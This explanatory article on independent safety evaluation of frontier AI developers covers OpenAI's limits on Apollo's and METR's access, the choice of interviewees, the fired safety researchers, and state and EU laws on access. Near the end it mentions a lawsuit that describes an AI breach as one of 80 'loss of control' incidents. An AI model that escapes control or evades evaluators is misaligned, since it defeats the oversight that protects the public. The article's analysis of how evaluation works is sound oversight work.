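Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, which are a real risk when outsiders hear only part of a story. But it could also keep an accurate account of a skipped test out of the report if no document records it.

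Redacting a report hides evidence from the public after the evaluator has taken it into account, whereas keeping evidence outside the agreed scope also hides it from the evaluator, who may not know it exists. A company that is mainly worried about publicity can redact its secrets from the report and still give evaluators broad access. Scope limits are easier to justify when the evaluators themselves might leak the information or take it to a competitor.

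### The dispute over narrow scopes

Many safety researchers said that the November agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message one another. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she adds that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

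A company can limit an evaluation more by choosing the interviewees than by capping their number. Suppose ten of a company's 500 technical staff know that someone skipped a required test. An evaluator who picks 30 people at random has a 46 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 30, it can leave out all ten. Apollo can suggest interviewees, which helps when it already knows whom to ask for, but OpenAI makes the final choice.

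According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from assessors if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it could look bad. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

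The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model without its safeguards, or study the filters that block dangerous requests, would learn things that a criminal could use. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once. Having employees observe protects secrets but prevents private interviews, unless the evaluators can talk to staff without the observer.

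Companies also need staff to supervise the evaluators, prepare records and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate the work, and that both sides follow a common standard so they don't have to negotiate every term. A pilot can reveal practical problems before either side commits to more. But METR at Anthropic suggests that much broader access is already practical, since its evaluators can use most of the systems that Anthropic's own risk staff use, with only a few categories excluded.

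The critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in early October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised them far more.

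OpenAI says that all three researchers violated its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter describes, but gives no details. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, other employees may now be unsure how much they can safely tell an evaluator. The researchers said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the dismissals had already had a chilling effect on former colleagues.

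In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. A financial auditor in that position would give no opinion. Apollo's reports are supposed to include the questions it could not assess, so readers should at least be able to avoid mistaking an unanswered question for reassurance.

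A narrow scope can still produce strong evidence if the company can't tailor it to hide a problem. METR's assignment covers only one training run, but METR and OpenAI chose it by size, and OpenAI can't easily change which of its runs is the largest. By contrast, a company that gives access to "selected" models could omit the worst one. Evaluators could reduce this risk by getting a complete list of training runs and models, checking it against records of computing use, and choosing some entries themselves. The company would not know in advance which secrets evaluators would see, though they would see no more than they do now.

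More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A company may not invite back an evaluator who criticises it too harshly. Financial auditors are also tempted to soften their criticism because their clients pay them, but a listed company can't choose to go without an audit.

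### What governments require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page document doesn't specify how evaluators should work, what they should see or who should choose them, so a short assessment of one model might satisfy it as easily as a full audit of a company's safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord in connection with their evaluation programmes.

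Financial auditors have a legal right of access. British company law, for example, lets them see a company's books at any time and makes it a crime to knowingly mislead them. AI laws have so far emphasized disclosure more than access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to give any of them access. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, likewise requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

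California's law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company has followed its framework. This gives safety commitments a legal force that voluntary ones lack, and someone will have to decide what counts as material. A developer that claimed full compliance would clearly have misled the public if it had never run its most important test, but less clearly if it had only missed one minor deadline.

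The European Commission has stronger powers of access. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels match the Code of Practice's three standards for outside evaluations: AL1 "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art" and AL3 "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for releases with significant jumps in ability and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result.

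A court can get more access than any of these evaluators. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations. If the case reaches discovery, California's lawyers could demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including people OpenAI would not have put on an approved list.
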